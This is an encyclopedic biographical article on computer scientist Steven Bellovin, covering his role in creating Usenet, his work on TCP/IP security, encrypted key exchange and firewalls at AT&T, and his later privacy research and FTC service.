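# Steven M. Bellovin: Usenet, Internet Security, and Technology Law and Policy

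## Who is Steven Bellovin, and what was his part in creating Usenet?

Steven M. Bellovin is an American computer scientist who helped create Usenet, one of the first large online discussion networks, and has since worked on computer security and the law and policy around it. According to his curriculum vitae, he earned a BA at Columbia University in 1972, then an MS (1977) and a PhD (1982) at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). He worked at AT&T, mostly on security, from 1982 to 2004, and was a professor at Columbia from 2005 to 2025. During that time he also served as chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (2012–13) and technology scholar of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2016). Since 2025 he has been a senior affiliate scholar at Georgetown University's Institute for Technology Law and Policy.

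Bellovin wrote his doctoral dissertation, *Verifiably Correct Code Generation Using Predicate Transformers*, under the computer scientist David Parnas. It was about how to prove that a compiler is correct when it generates code, the stage at which it turns a programmer's text into instructions for a machine. A predicate transformer is a mathematical rule for working out what must be true before a piece of program runs for a given condition to be true afterwards. The dissertation had little to do with networks. In Giganews' *Usenet Interview with Tom Truscott* (2007), Truscott, another of Usenet's founders, called Usenet an unofficial project for their spare time.

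### The setting in 1979

Unix is an operating system, the software that runs a computer and shares it among its users. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, developed it, and by 1979 many university departments ran it on minicomputers, which were about the size of a refrigerator or two. Few of these machines had any link to the outside. The ARPANET, the government network from which the internet grew, was open only to the military, defence contractors and sites with Defense Department research contracts. Departments without such a contract could still connect their computers by telephone, but to exchange anything over the line, two computers need a protocol, an agreed set of rules for what each side sends and when.

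Encryption, which also comes into the story early, scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, in practice a long number, can read it. In older encryption, both parties hold the same key and have to keep it secret. Public-key encryption, which was new in the late 1970s, gives each person a pair of linked keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message that only the private key can unscramble. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. But the check is of little use if you can't tell whose public key you have.

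### Who did what

Bellovin wrote the fullest account of Usenet's beginnings. He started a series of blog posts on the subject with *The Early History of Usenet, Part I* (Bellovin, 2019), warning that nobody had taken notes at the time. He then reworked the story in *Netnews* (Bellovin, 2024) for the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, which printed it in 2025. Truscott's interviews and the original announcement provide a check on his memory and correct it on a few points.

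In the autumn of 1979, the computer science department at Duke University moved to the Seventh Edition of Unix. The upgrade broke a small program that showed announcements to users, but the new release also included uucp, a set of programs that copied files and ran commands between computers over telephone lines. Tom Truscott, a graduate student at Duke, had just spent a summer at Bell Labs and felt cut off from other Unix users, whose newsletter came out erratically. He told Hauben (1998), in *Interview with Tom Truscott*, that he and another Duke student, Jim Ellis, were having a rambling conversation about all this one night when the idea of posting a message on one machine and having it appear on all the others "just popped out". Bellovin, as best he can remember, also attributes the idea to Truscott and Ellis.

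The two of them brought in Bellovin, from UNC about ten miles away, and Dennis Rockwell, from Duke. Bellovin at first left Rockwell out of his account but added him in a later post. Bellovin remembers one planning meeting, while Truscott remembers a few. The group decided on Usenet's basic functions and the format for transmitting articles. Bellovin had been programming for about 14 years and understood IBM's communications software well enough to see how hard it would be to design a new protocol, so they built on uucp, which most research universities already had.

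Bellovin then went back to Chapel Hill and wrote the first version of Netnews, the software that ran the network. It was a shell script, a list of ordinary Unix commands run in order, and was about 150 lines long. He chose a script because compiling even a small program on UNC's slow computer took too long when he was trying out new ideas. Truscott remembered the result as "impressively slow, but it worked!" Once the format had settled, Bellovin rewrote the script in the programming language C. He never released that version publicly, and both programs are lost. He looked for the script in the early 1990s but could not find it.

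Other sites received a version called "A-news". The article in the *Annals* credits it to Truscott and Stephen Daniel, also a Duke student, but Bellovin, on his blog, and Truscott, in both of his interviews, name Daniel as the author. Truscott also describes changes that "we" made to the program later, so most likely Daniel wrote it and Truscott worked on it afterwards.

Truscott remembers the naming of Usenet more accurately than Bellovin does. Bellovin recalls that the group chose "Usenet" at the planning meeting, in imitation of Usenix, the Unix users' association. Truscott told Hauben that they hadn't decided on a name and that the first announcement used none. The January 1980 text supports Truscott's account. In it, Truscott and Ellis (1980) invited Unix sites to join "a uucp-based computer communication network" but never named it. The text's title, *First Official Announcement of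 USENET*, comes from a later publisher.

Usenix gave Bellovin, Truscott and Ellis its Lifetime Achievement Award in 1995 "for their work in creating USENET". Bellovin jokes in *Informal Bio* that the statute of limitations had expired.

### How an article travelled

The announcement included a sample article by Bellovin, a correction to cron, the Unix program that runs jobs at set times. Its first line is "Aunc.173". The letter A marked the version of the format, so that a later version could start with something else. The rest was the article's identifier, which combined the name of the originating machine (unc), a full stop and a serial number. The second line listed the newsgroups, the named sections to which the article belonged. The third, "duke!unc!smb", showed that the user smb had posted the article at unc and that it had since passed through duke. The date, title and text followed.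 The article in the *Annals* wrongly describes the header as ending at the date, since the sample has a title line after it.

UNC's machine stored the article in a file named after its identifier. It then used uucp to copy the file to each neighbouring machine and run the rnews command there to take it in. Each neighbour did the same for its own neighbours until every site had the article, a method engineers call flooding. Without safeguards, flooding would have sent articles round in circles, because the first network contained a loop in which Duke's main machine, its physiology department's machine and UNC's machine were all linked to one another. To prevent this, a machine never sent an article to a site already named in the path, and it dropped any second copy whose identifier matched the name of a file already on its disk. Readers could also use the path as a return address to email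 the poster, because uucp mail used the same notation.

The group considered a more efficient protocol, in which one machine would offer a list of article identifiers and the other would ask for the articles it lacked. They turned it down because most sites would be in contact with Duke by telephone only once a night. A site would see the list on the first night, ask for an article on the second and get it on the third.

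Duke made the calls because very few sites had equipment that could dial under a computer's control. Truscott and Ellis offered to poll any site that asked, meaning that Duke's computer would call the site to deliver and collect articles. Duke would then bill the site for the calls. They estimated night rates at about 50 cents for three minutes, or $15 a month for a daily call. Duke had two outgoing lines, which allowed 24 five-minute calls an hour. Faculty had to know about the arrangement because someone in the department's office had to send out the bills.

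The students built their own dialling equipment because AT&T leased automatic diallers by the month, and they couldn't ask a department to pay for that. They could get an acoustic coupler, a cradle that held an ordinary handset and passed data through it as sound. Duke's students worked out how to make one dial, and Bellovin designed his own variant, which a UNC technician built. They put a relay (an electrically controlled switch) in the telephone line and wired it to a control signal on the computer's serial port. Closing the relay was equivalent to lifting the receiver, and briefly opening it three times in a row dialled a 3, because a rotary telephone dials by interrupting the circuit. The timing was only approximate, but it worked because telephone exchanges already tolerated worn and dirty dials. Bellovin admits that the scheme "certainly violated phone company tariffs".

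### One or two articles a day

Bellovin's best-known mistake was in the article identifier. Seventh Edition Unix allowed 14 characters in a file name. The machine's name took eight and the full stop took one, which left five for the serial number, so no site could number more than 99,999 articles. He thought this was enough because he expected one or two articles a day from a network that would never exceed 50 to 100 sites. *On the Early Days of Usenet*, a 1998 article by Michael and Ronda Hauben, quotes an earlier statement in which he made clear that he meant one or two a day across the whole network. At two a day, a single site posting everything would have taken about 137 years to run out of numbers.

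Bellovin put the traffic of 2019 at more than 100 million posts a day. Divided evenly among his maximum of 100 sites, that is a million a day each, enough to use up five digits in under two and a half hours. In *Netnews*, a draft of the *Annals* article, Bellovin (2023) cited a commercial provider's average of 196 tebibytes a day for February 2023, and the final version gives 300 for March 2024. A 1979 modem, at 30 characters a second, would take well over 200,000 years to send one day's traffic at the lower figure. Much of this traffic is apparently music and video, often pirated, so these totals are weak evidence of how badly he misjudged demand for discussion.

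Bellovin's forecast was also too low for Usenet's early years, which are a fairer test of it, though this took time to show. By the summer of 1980 only a handful of sites had joined, and for a while even one article a day looked optimistic. That changed when Mary Ann Horton, a doctoral student at Berkeley, set up a gateway that gave new sites something to read. It fed two busy ARPANET mailing lists into Usenet, one on science fiction and one on the social effects of networks. By 1987, according to the Stargate Internet Museum's *Usenet, 1979*, the network had more than 5,000 machines, fifty times the maximum he had predicted.

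Bellovin was not alone in the mistake. Truscott told Giganews that the founders had a newsletter in mind, with ten or twenty items a month. The five-digit limit did less harm than the way the software tracked reading. Bellovin points out that he could have avoided the limit by giving each site its own directory, had he seen the need. But his software recorded only the time up to which a user had read, so it couldn't keep track of an article that someone skipped and wanted to read later. This was tolerable with two articles a day but hopeless with fifty, and A-news inherited the flaw.

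Horton's recollections, which the Haubens quote in *On the Early Days of Usenet*, match Bellovin's here. By the spring of 1981, she wrote, people needed to read by newsgroup and to stop partway. She designed a replacement, B-news, with Matt Glickman, a high-school student who had walked into her office looking for a project. Glickman did most of the coding over his spring break. B-news kept a list of the articles each user had read, changed the header to a format much closer to email's, and added control messages that could cancel an article or create a newsgroup.

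Growth also made mail awkward, because a sender had to list every machine on the route. Bellovin wrote a program to calculate the shortest uucp path to a destination. Peter Honeyman rewrote it completely, and the two described the result, pathalias, at a Usenix conference in 1986, in what was Bellovin's first published paper. He concedes that the shorter routes were even less reliable than the long ones.

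### Keys, abuse and the Backbone Cabal

The founders knew that the network would need some management, if only to let people cancel their own posts, and that doing this securely would take cryptography. They had read the early papers on public-key encryption, and Seventh Edition Unix even came with a command for public-key mail. But they got stuck on how a site that received a signed message, along with a key said to belong to Duke, could know that the key was Duke's.

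The usual answer now is a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted body that a given key belongs to a given party. A student at MIT had described certificates in a 1978 bachelor's thesis, but the group had no reason to know it existed, and nobody was in a position to run the trusted body. They also didn't know how long a secure key had to be. Checking only immediate neighbours wouldn't have helped, because a forger could write a false path that made an article seem to come from several machines away. Any user at a site could also run uucp's remote command directly and bypass the news software. So they left authentication out. As Bellovin puts it, "Promising false security is worse than leaving things insecure." They were also unaware that American law treated cryptographic software as a munition and required a licence to export it, which would have caused legal trouble.

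Truscott and Ellis treated abuse lightly in the announcement. They wrote that it would generally be "straightforward to detect when abuse has occurred and who did it", even though anyone could easily forge a path. According to Bellovin, the sentence echoes an article by Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, about users who hog a machine's resources. Truscott and Ellis added that experience would show which uses were abuses. Their answer to the question of who would be responsible when something bad happened began "Not us!" The founders did not want a committee until the network was running and its users knew what the real problems were.

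For some years, informal pressure was the main check on behavior on Usenet. Nearly everyone had an account through a university department or a corporate laboratory, which could discipline anyone who went too far. Bellovin felt a little of this pressure on his first day at Bell Labs, when a director three levels above him said he had seen Bellovin's "flames" (angry posts) on Netnews. But a neo-Nazi was posting very early on, and as access spread, more and more users had no employer or school with a reason to care. B-news made forgery more tempting because its control messages were not authenticated. Ritchie called B-news "a tool of the devil" when he greeted Bellovin, who was interviewing at Bell Labs in 1982.

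What authority existed on Usenet came from paying the telephone bills. A few sites with generous budgets relayed most of the traffic, and their administrators, with a few veterans including Bellovin, became the "Backbone Cabal". They had no formal power, but a newsgroup that all of them refused to carry would hardly travel beyond its home region. In *The Early History of Usenet, Part IX*, Bellovin (2019) describes their largest act, the Great Renaming, which sorted newsgroups into broad subject hierarchies so that sites could choose what to carry. He says the aim was to reduce the load on sites, and he rejects the charge of censorship. Because he was a member, his account can't settle the question of motives. He concedes that the sorting was political, since everyone knew that moving a group to the "talk" hierarchy would sharply cut its distribution.

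Opponents responded by creating "alt", a hierarchy outside the Cabal's control, and it flourished. Bellovin's article in the *Annals* attributes the Cabal's end to complaints that it lacked legitimacy. Bumgarner, in *The Great Renaming FAQ*, mainly credits the spread of a protocol for sending news over the internet, and describes how two users got a PC in a Los Angeles living room onto the official map of the backbone. The two explanations are compatible, because complaints could do little while the Cabal's members paid for the only practical routes, which was no longer the case by the late 1980s. Votes on new newsgroups took over part of the Cabal's role, but Bellovin (2020), in *The Early History of Usenet, Part X*, judges that the voting scheme was "very easily abused". Nobody had settled whether votes should go to every user or every administrator, or whether sites should be weighted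 by size or by the traffic they relayed.

In that post, and again in the *Annals*, Bellovin assesses the design. He thinks uucp and flooding were plainly right for 1979, and that a star of sites around a few hubs was unavoidable while so few sites could dial out. He is a little less sure about leaving out cryptography. One of the 2019 posts calls it the right choice for 1979 but not necessarily for later, the 2020 post calls it "a somewhat harder call", and the *Annals* article calls it "likely correct". He says the "one huge mistake" was that the designers never planned for success. He thinks it would have been easy to include a deeper hierarchy of newsgroups and a more flexible header, and to ask what would happen if the traffic estimate was far too low. He is judging his own work, but the faults he lists are largely the ones that Horton and Glickman set out to fix in 1981, which is decent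 evidence that he picked the right ones.

Bellovin doesn't think better cryptography would have solved the problem of governing Usenet. Existing cryptography can split control among a group of trustees so that a minimum number must agree before anything happens, but it can't determine who chooses the trustees or what they may do. He concludes more generally that engineers can't design the mechanism or decide who should hold the keys until people have agreed on a policy and on who will enforce it.

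## What did he contribute to internet security at Bell Labs and AT&T?

When Bellovin joined Bell Labs at Murray Hill, New Jersey, in 1982, he took charge of one and a half of the first three Ethernet cables at AT&T. Other laboratories connected their own cables, and he spent much of his time tracing faults, many of them caused by misconfigured machines. Once, a new workstation on the main cable assigned itself the address of the gateway, the machine that passed traffic between networks. In *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"* (2004), Bellovin recalled concluding that anything that could happen by accident could also happen on purpose. A teenager known as Shadow Hawk then broke into several AT&T computers. Bellovin and some of his colleagues had set up detectors for attempts to fetch password files with uucp, the programs that had carried Usenet, and Shadow Hawk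 gave himself away by trying to do this.

### Forged addresses and guessable numbers

These incidents led to Bellovin's *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989), an analysis of the protocols the internet runs on. He deliberately left out programming errors. He later explained that bugs are temporary, but a flaw in a protocol is very hard to fix once many machines depend on it.

Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying the address of the machine that supposedly sent it. The sender fills in that address, so a dishonest sender can fill in someone else's. The rlogin and rsh commands in Berkeley's version of Unix nevertheless used this address to identify "trusted" machines, whose users could log in to another machine or run programs on it without a password.

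A forged address is not quite enough for an attack, because the replies go to the address's real owner. TCP, the protocol that provides reliable connections, opens each one with three messages. The client sends a starting number, the server acknowledges it and sends a starting number of its own, and the client acknowledges that. A forger who never sees the server's number can't send the third message unless he can guess it. Robert T. Morris showed in a 1985 Bell Labs report that he could. In Berkeley Unix the number went up by a fixed amount every second, and by half that amount with every new connection. The attack went like this:

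1. The attacker opens an ordinary connection to the server and notes its starting number.
2. He requests a second connection, giving the trusted machine's address as his own.
3. The server sends its new starting number to the trusted machine. The attacker doesn't see it, but he can calculate what it must be.
4. He acknowledges the calculated number, still under the false address, and sends a command for the server to run.

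The trusted machine would normally cancel a connection it did not start, so the attacker has to overload the machine first or wait until it is down.

In a January 1995 post, *More on the new CERT advisory*, Bellovin credited Morris with discovering the attack and said that he himself had "generalized (and publicized)" it. As part of the generalizing, he calculated that Berkeley could not have prevented the attack by following the TCP specification, which called for a counter that went up about 250,000 times a second. An attacker who could predict the travel time of his packets to within 10 milliseconds would have only 2,500 numbers to choose from. If each try took five seconds, Bellovin expected the attacker to have a reasonable chance of success in 7,500 seconds and near-certainty within a day. The odds are about 45% and 99.9% if each try is an independent one-in-2,500 chance. He added in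 a footnote that the internet of 1989 might be too erratic for such precise timing, but that it was no comfort that "the security of a network relies on its low quality of service".

His remedy in 1989 was to generate the starting numbers by encrypting a counter with a secret key. The attack got little attention until Kevin Mitnick used it against the security researcher Tsutomu Shimomura in late 1994. Bellovin (1996), in *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks*, then proposed a better method, which amounts to this formula:

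starting number = M + F(local address, local port, remote address, remote port, secret)

M is a steadily rising clock, and a port is a number that identifies a program at one end of the connection. F is a cryptographic hash, a function whose output nobody can predict without knowing the secret. An attacker who opens his own connection learns the value of F for his own address, but this doesn't help him work out the value for the trusted machine's address. The sequence numbers still rise with the clock between any given pair of endpoints, which TCP relies on to tell stray old packets from new ones.

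The proposal appeared as an informational memo, not a standard, and Bellovin wrote in it that the right answer was cryptographic authentication everywhere. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, put the scheme on its standards track in 2012 with a successor document, RFC 6528.

In 2004 Bellovin was disappointed with how few systems had adopted his defense against TCP sequence number guessing. One reason was the extra computation it required at the start of each connection. He had mistakenly written in 1989 that this didn't matter, but it mattered a lot for the very large web servers that came later. Many manufacturers instead added random amounts to the sequence number counter. This was weaker than it looked, because the sum of many random steps tends to fall close to its average, which leaves an attacker a fairly small range to search.

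In his retrospective, Bellovin acknowledged several errors. He had misdescribed how Morris silenced the trusted machine, and he "got a lot wrong" about encryption hardware. He had also missed an easier attack on rlogin and rsh. These programs converted the source address to a name and checked the name, but whoever owns a block of internet addresses also controls the names that a lookup returns for them. An attacker could therefore register his own machine under a trusted name without forging any packets. Bellovin also accepted two criticisms that Stephen Kent had published in July 1989. One was that he had not clearly distinguished Berkeley's inventions from the official protocols. The other, which he thought more important, was that the designers of TCP had never promised that its sequence numbers would provide security, so the fault lay with the programs that relied on them for security.

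He stood by the main conclusions of his 1989 paper, that a source address is no proof of who sent a message and that protocols need unpredictable numbers, and by 2004 few specialists disagreed. For years he had said that forged routing messages, which divert traffic by advertising false paths, were the only attack in the paper that nobody had seen in practice. By 2004 spammers were using them, and there was still no workable defence. The paper had set aside buggy code, which was a sound way to find flaws that would last, but he judged that such code now caused most of the internet's security problems.

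### Encrypted key exchange

In 1990 Bellovin and a Bell Labs colleague, Michael Merritt, were looking for weaknesses in Kerberos, a system that lets a user type a password once and then get encrypted connections to many servers. According to Bellovin's 2006 lecture slides, *Encrypted Key Exchange*, they found several flaws and then wondered whether the password itself was a risk.

Bellovin and Merritt (1992), in *Encrypted Key Exchange*, used a simple login to show how an eavesdropper could discover a password. Alice's computer picks a random session key, encrypts it with her password and sends it to Bob's computer. Bob's computer decrypts the key and uses it to encrypt its reply, "Terminal type:". An eavesdropper who records both messages can then work through a list of, for example, a million likely passwords. He decrypts the first message with each password and tries the result as a key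 to the second, which turns into "Terminal type:" instead of gibberish when the password is right. At a thousand tests a second, he can try the whole list in under 17 minutes without Alice or Bob noticing, whereas trying a million passwords at the login prompt would be slow and conspicuous. Guessing from such a list was realistic, since one study they cited had cracked a quarter of 15,000 real password entries.

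The attack works because the eavesdropper can tell when a guessed password is correct. Bellovin and Merritt's solution, encrypted key exchange (EKE), uses the password to encrypt only numbers that look random, so the eavesdropper can't tell a right guess from a wrong one. The version that has lasted best builds on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a 1976 method that lets two people agree on a secret over a line others can hear.

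Take a base of 2 and do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. Bob secretly picks 6 and sends 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 9. Alice raises Bob's 9 to the power 3, Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 6, and both get 3. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way for an eavesdropper to get from the two public values to the shared one. But plain Diffie-Hellman doesn't show Alice whom she is talking to, and an attacker in the middle could set up one key with her and another with Bob. EKE prevents this by encrypting the public values with the password:

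1. Alice picks a random number *a* and sends her name, along with the value of 2ᵃ (in practice with a suitable base and a huge modulus) encrypted with the password.
2. Bob decrypts it, picks a random number *b* and calculates the shared key K. He sends 2ᵇ encrypted with the password, and a random challenge encrypted with K.
3. Alice decrypts 2ᵇ, calculates K and recovers the challenge. She sends it back with a challenge of her own, both encrypted with K.
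4. Bob checks his challenge and returns hers, encrypted with K. Each now knows that the other has the password.

The eavesdropper can record all this and try his million passwords on the first message, but he can't tell from the results which one is right. The right password gives him 2ᵃ, which looks as random as the numbers the wrong ones give him, because with a well-chosen base the powers are spread evenly over the whole range. (The powers of 2 modulo 11 are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, which is every value from 1 to 10.) Checking a guess against the encrypted challenges requires K, and to get K he would have to solve the Diffie-Hellman problem again for every password on his list. He can still pretend to be Alice and try one password per login, but Bob can see and count the failures.

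EKE also avoided the problem that had stopped the designers of Usenet, who could not tell whose public key they had. It needs no certificates or trusted third party, because the password ties each public value to its sender.

Bellovin and Merritt pointed out that the method is sensitive to small departures from randomness. If the modulus is only slightly more than half the largest number the encrypted block can hold, about half of all wrong passwords will decrypt the block to a number too big to be valid, and an attacker can rule them out. Each new session uses fresh random numbers and lets the attacker eliminate about half of the remaining passwords, so about 20 recorded sessions would reduce a million candidates to one. Bellovin and Merritt recommended using a modulus close to a power of two, or adding random multiples of the modulus to fill the range.

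They also offered versions based on other public-key systems, but those did badly. In RSA, the best-known system, one part of the public key is always odd, which lets an attacker rule out half the wrong guesses unless the designer disguises it. Sarvar Patel later found stronger attacks on the RSA version. According to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Hao and van Oorschot (2022), Patel concluded that only a radical redesign could stop them. Zhang found in *New Approaches to Password Authenticated Key Exchange based on RSA* that most later attempts to use RSA had also failed. Bellovin conceded in his 2006 slides that all variants except the original Diffie-Hellman one "have been cracked".

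Three other cryptographers published a security proof for that version in 2000, but it covers a slightly modified protocol and assumes an ideal cipher that leaks nothing, even under a weak password. Hao and van Oorschot report that nobody found a satisfactory real cipher to replace the ideal one, and the password standard that the engineering body IEEE completed in 2008 did not include the protocol.

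Basic EKE also required Bob's computer to store the password itself, so a thief who copied the file could immediately log in as Alice. In *Augmented Encrypted Key Exchange* (1993), Bellovin and Merritt addressed this by deriving a pair of signature keys from the password. The computer stores only the public key, and the two sides run EKE with that key in place of the password. Alice then signs the session key with her private key, which she can calculate only from the password, and sends the result. A thief with the file can still impersonate the computer to Alice and run a dictionary attack on the stored key. But he can't log in as her until the attack succeeds, which it may never do if her password is good.

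The two inventors obtained American patents on the basic protocol in 1993 and on remote authentication in 1995. The field the inventors started is now called password-authenticated key exchange, and Hao and van Oorschot describe prolonged patent disputes in it during the 2000s. Other people designed the protocols now in wide use, including those behind newer Wi-Fi passwords and credential recovery in Apple's iCloud. Most ordinary websites still have users send them the password.

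Researchers looking for protocols that can withstand quantum computers have returned to EKE because its outer layer works with many kinds of public key. Bartusek and Januzelli (2026) write in *Natural Barriers to Quantum Extraction* that the dominant approach is a descendant of EKE that encrypts only one of the two public values. They proved that a family of such protocols fails the field's strictest definition of security against a quantum attacker, which requires a protocol to stay safe when combined with any others. This result does not give an attacker a way to find passwords, and they also proved that one common form meets a weaker definition, which covers a protocol running on its own.

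In 2019, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy gave a Test of Time award to the 1992 paper that introduced EKE. It was one of ten papers the conference picked from its first fifteen years.

### Firewalls

A firewall sits between two networks and lets through only the traffic its rules allow. Bellovin had described one in 1989 without using the word. He suggested that gateways reject any packet that arrives from outside with an inside source address, which stops Morris's attack whenever the trusted machine is on the inside. In 2004 he could not explain why he hadn't called it a firewall, since he had already been using the term in email for years.

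He and William Cheswick, another Bell Labs researcher, wrote one of the first books on the subject, *Firewalls and Internet Security*, which Addison-Wesley published in 1994. A second edition followed in 2003, with Aviel Rubin as a third author. Between the two editions, *Scientific American* ran a two-page explanation of firewalls by Cheswick and Bellovin, a sign that interest had spread beyond network administrators.

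The simpler kind of firewall is a packet filter, which compares the addresses and port numbers on each packet with a list of rules. It might admit mail to one machine and discard everything else. A filter is fast and cheap, but it checks little of what the packets contain, and one careless rule can let in unwanted traffic. An application gateway runs a separate program for each service, such as mail or file transfer. The program accepts the outside connection, checks the request and opens a second connection to the inside, so no packets pass straight through. This allows much finer control and better records, but someone has to write a program for every service, and the extra step adds some delay.

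Bellovin and his colleagues also used AT&T's own gateway to observe attacks, replacing most of its standard services with programs that logged them. *There Be Dragons* (Bellovin, 1992) describes what they saw, from attempts to log in as "guest" to forged packets aimed at file-sharing software. He suspected that many other sites were being probed in the same way without knowing it, because standard software kept no useful records. Outsiders had almost no legitimate accounts on the gateway, so nearly any attempt to log in was suspicious. Anyone who asked for the password file got a fake one, and those who cracked it found a message asking why they were wasting their time. In *An Evening with Berferd*, a chapter of the 1994 book, Cheswick tells how he, Bellovin and two colleagues toyed with one intruder from behind the gateway's protection. After a couple of years most of the attacks had become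 routine, and the logs ran to megabytes a day.

Some network specialists thought firewalls were an excuse for neglecting the security of individual machines. In July 1992 a Usenet reader asked why he could reach a site with a test signal but could not log in. Ioannidis (1992) replied that the site had a firewall because its managers were "too lazy to beef up their host security". The criticism has some force, since a site that relies on its firewall has little protection once an attacker is inside. Bellovin himself had warned of this in 1989, when he noted that suspicious gateways would not help if the impersonated machine lay outside the area they guarded, and he wrote in his 2004 commentary that firewalls "don't defend against insider attacks". Laptops made this problem worse, because an employee could take one home, outside the firewall, and bring it back infected.

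Bellovin proposed the distributed firewall in a 1999 article. The administrator still writes a single policy for the whole organisation, but every computer receives a copy and applies it to its own traffic. Computers identify one another by cryptographic certificates, so their location on the network no longer matters. A laptop in a hotel follows the same rules as a desktop in the office, and an intruder who has taken over one office machine gains no special access to the others. Bellovin lists a 2000 paper on an implementation, written with three co-authors, and a 2006 patent. An intruder with full control of a computer can switch off the rules on it but couldn't do the same to a separate firewall at the edge of the network, so there is a good case for using both.

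### Standards work and honours

Bellovin also helped decide what went into the internet's standards. He sat on the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, from 1996 to 2002, and co-directed the IETF's security area from 2002 to 2004. From 2000 to 2002 he chaired an IETF working group on tracing packets to their real source, a problem created by forged addresses. The draft he co-wrote lapsed, but by 2004 the IETF was refusing to standardise any protocol whose only compulsory authentication was an unencrypted password, and accepted trust based on addresses only in very restricted circumstances.

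The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2001 for his contributions to network applications and security. In 2006, after he had left AT&T for Columbia, he received the 2007 National Computer Systems Security Award from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency.

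## What did he do at Columbia, the FTC and the US privacy board?

Bellovin became a professor of computer science at Columbia in 2005. He had taught part-time at the University of Pennsylvania during his last two years at AT&T, and he continued to consult for the company until 2012. In 2014 Columbia gave him the Percy K. and Vida L. W. Hudson professorship. He also became an affiliate of Columbia's law school, in 2017 according to his CV and in 2018 according to Columbia Engineering's *Steven M. Bellovin*. He spent the 2018–19 academic year on sabbatical at Fordham law school's Center for Law and Information Policy. In 2025 he retired from Columbia and joined the Georgetown institute.

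His cryptography research also focused increasingly on protecting personal data. Columbia Engineering singles out his work on encrypted search, which lets a company running a database return the right records without being able to read the records or the query. A hospital could store its files with an outside company and look up every patient with a certain diagnosis without revealing the diagnosis or the patients' names to the company.

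In 2007 Bellovin and Cheswick, his co-author on firewalls, published a search method that uses encrypted Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that records which words a document contains. The bits all start at 0. Several hash functions turn each word into positions in the row, and the bits at those positions are set to 1. To look for a word, a computer checks the bits at that word's positions. If any of them is 0, the document doesn't contain the word. If they are all 1, it probably does, though other words may have set the same bits by chance. Bellovin and Cheswick added encryption because anyone holding an ordinary filter could test it for words he guessed.

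### Facebook settings and app policies

Privacy rules often rely on people to protect themselves by choosing the right settings or reading a company's policy. Some of Bellovin's work at Columbia tested whether people could do this.

He studied errors in people's Facebook privacy settings with Michelle Madejski and Maritza Johnson. They published a technical report, *The Failure of Online Social Network Privacy Settings*, in February 2011 and a further paper in 2012. In *The Promise of Privacy Controls*, the blogger Dissent (2011) reposted a summary by the privacy scholar Woodrow Hartzog, who wrote that the study found that Facebook's default settings "fail to capture real-world expectations". If defaults don't match what people expect, a site can't treat an unchanged setting as proof that the user wants the result. Hartzog noted that the British government had just reached a similar view,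 deciding that browser settings were not flexible enough to count on their own as consent to tracking under a new EU law.

The other project dealt with privacy policies. In 2014 Bellovin and Sebastian Zimmeck published Privee, a system for automatically analysing websites' privacy policies. In 2017 Zimmeck led a group of ten, including Bellovin, that used automated analysis to compare mobile apps with their privacy policies. This requires working out what data collection a policy discloses and what data the app is able to collect. Both are uncertain, since policies are often vague and an app may contain code that never runs. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate an app but doesn't prove that its maker lied. Still, software can check far more apps than a regulator's staff could check by hand.

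Such mismatches matter in American law because a company that breaks its own privacy policy has deceived its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against it.

### A year at the FTC

The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses. As the Mercatus Center explains, federal statutes cover education, finance, health and children's data, and the FTC has taken on much of the rest as more information has moved online. It mostly relies on a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Promising not to sell customers' data and then selling it is deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. Careless security can be unfair even if the company promised nothing. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this law, but it can bind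 the company to an order and seek fines if the company breaks it.

Cases like these depend on technical facts, and in 2010 the FTC created the post of chief technologist for Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. The agency expected him to help with its upcoming recommendations on online privacy and its enforcement actions. Neil Chilson, who later held the post, had much the same duties. According to the Benton Institute's *Acting FTC Chairman Ohlhausen Appoints Neil Chilson as Acting Chief Technologist*, he was to advise on the agency's own use of technology, the technical side of its cases, and policy.

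Bellovin was the FTC's second chief technologist. The Federal Trade Commission (2012) announced that he would replace Felten on 4 September, and he served until August 2013. In Columbia News' *Professor Bellovin Named FTC’s Chief Technologist* (2012), he said that the agency "helps ensure that companies keep their promises about security and privacy". In his first post on the FTC's technology blog, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *FTC Appoints New Chief Technologist*, he wrote that policing the online marketplace often involved complex issues, but that keeping promises to consumers was an essential requirement.

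An agency that acts after a company breaks a promise depends on other companies taking notice. Bellovin accepted that this approach has limits. The headline of Talking Points Memo's *FTC's New Chief Technologist* summed up his view of deterrence as "Deterrence Isn't Perfect" but still effective.

Bellovin's influence inside the FTC is hard to trace, partly because he said less in public than usual during the year. He told readers of his blog in *I'm Going to Washington* (2012) that he would post much less, avoid anything even vaguely near the FTC's work, and express only his personal opinions there. A chief technologist also only advises. The commissioners vote on whether to bring a case, so the FTC's actions in 2012–13 are not evidence of what Bellovin himself did.

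### The case against notice and consent

Bellovin came to think that companies' promises about privacy mostly mean little to consumers, although the FTC's work on broken promises assumes that they matter. In November 2018, when the Department of Commerce was asking for views on consumer privacy, Bellovin (2018) called the standard approach, notice and consent, "fatally flawed" in *Comments of Prof. Steven M. Bellovin*. He returned to the subject in *Rethinking Privacy Regulation*, which opened the first issue of a George Washington University law and technology journal in 2025.

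*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) describes the American form of notice and consent, in which a company posts a notice of its practices and the law treats people as agreeing if they keep doing business with it or fail to opt out. European law requires a clearer act of agreement. Bellovin rejected both forms in his 2018 comments, on the grounds that every privacy regulation in the world rested on the same fifty-year-old idea. That claim is too broad, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also lets organisations process data for reasons other than consent, such as carrying out a contract, though many websites still ask for consent.

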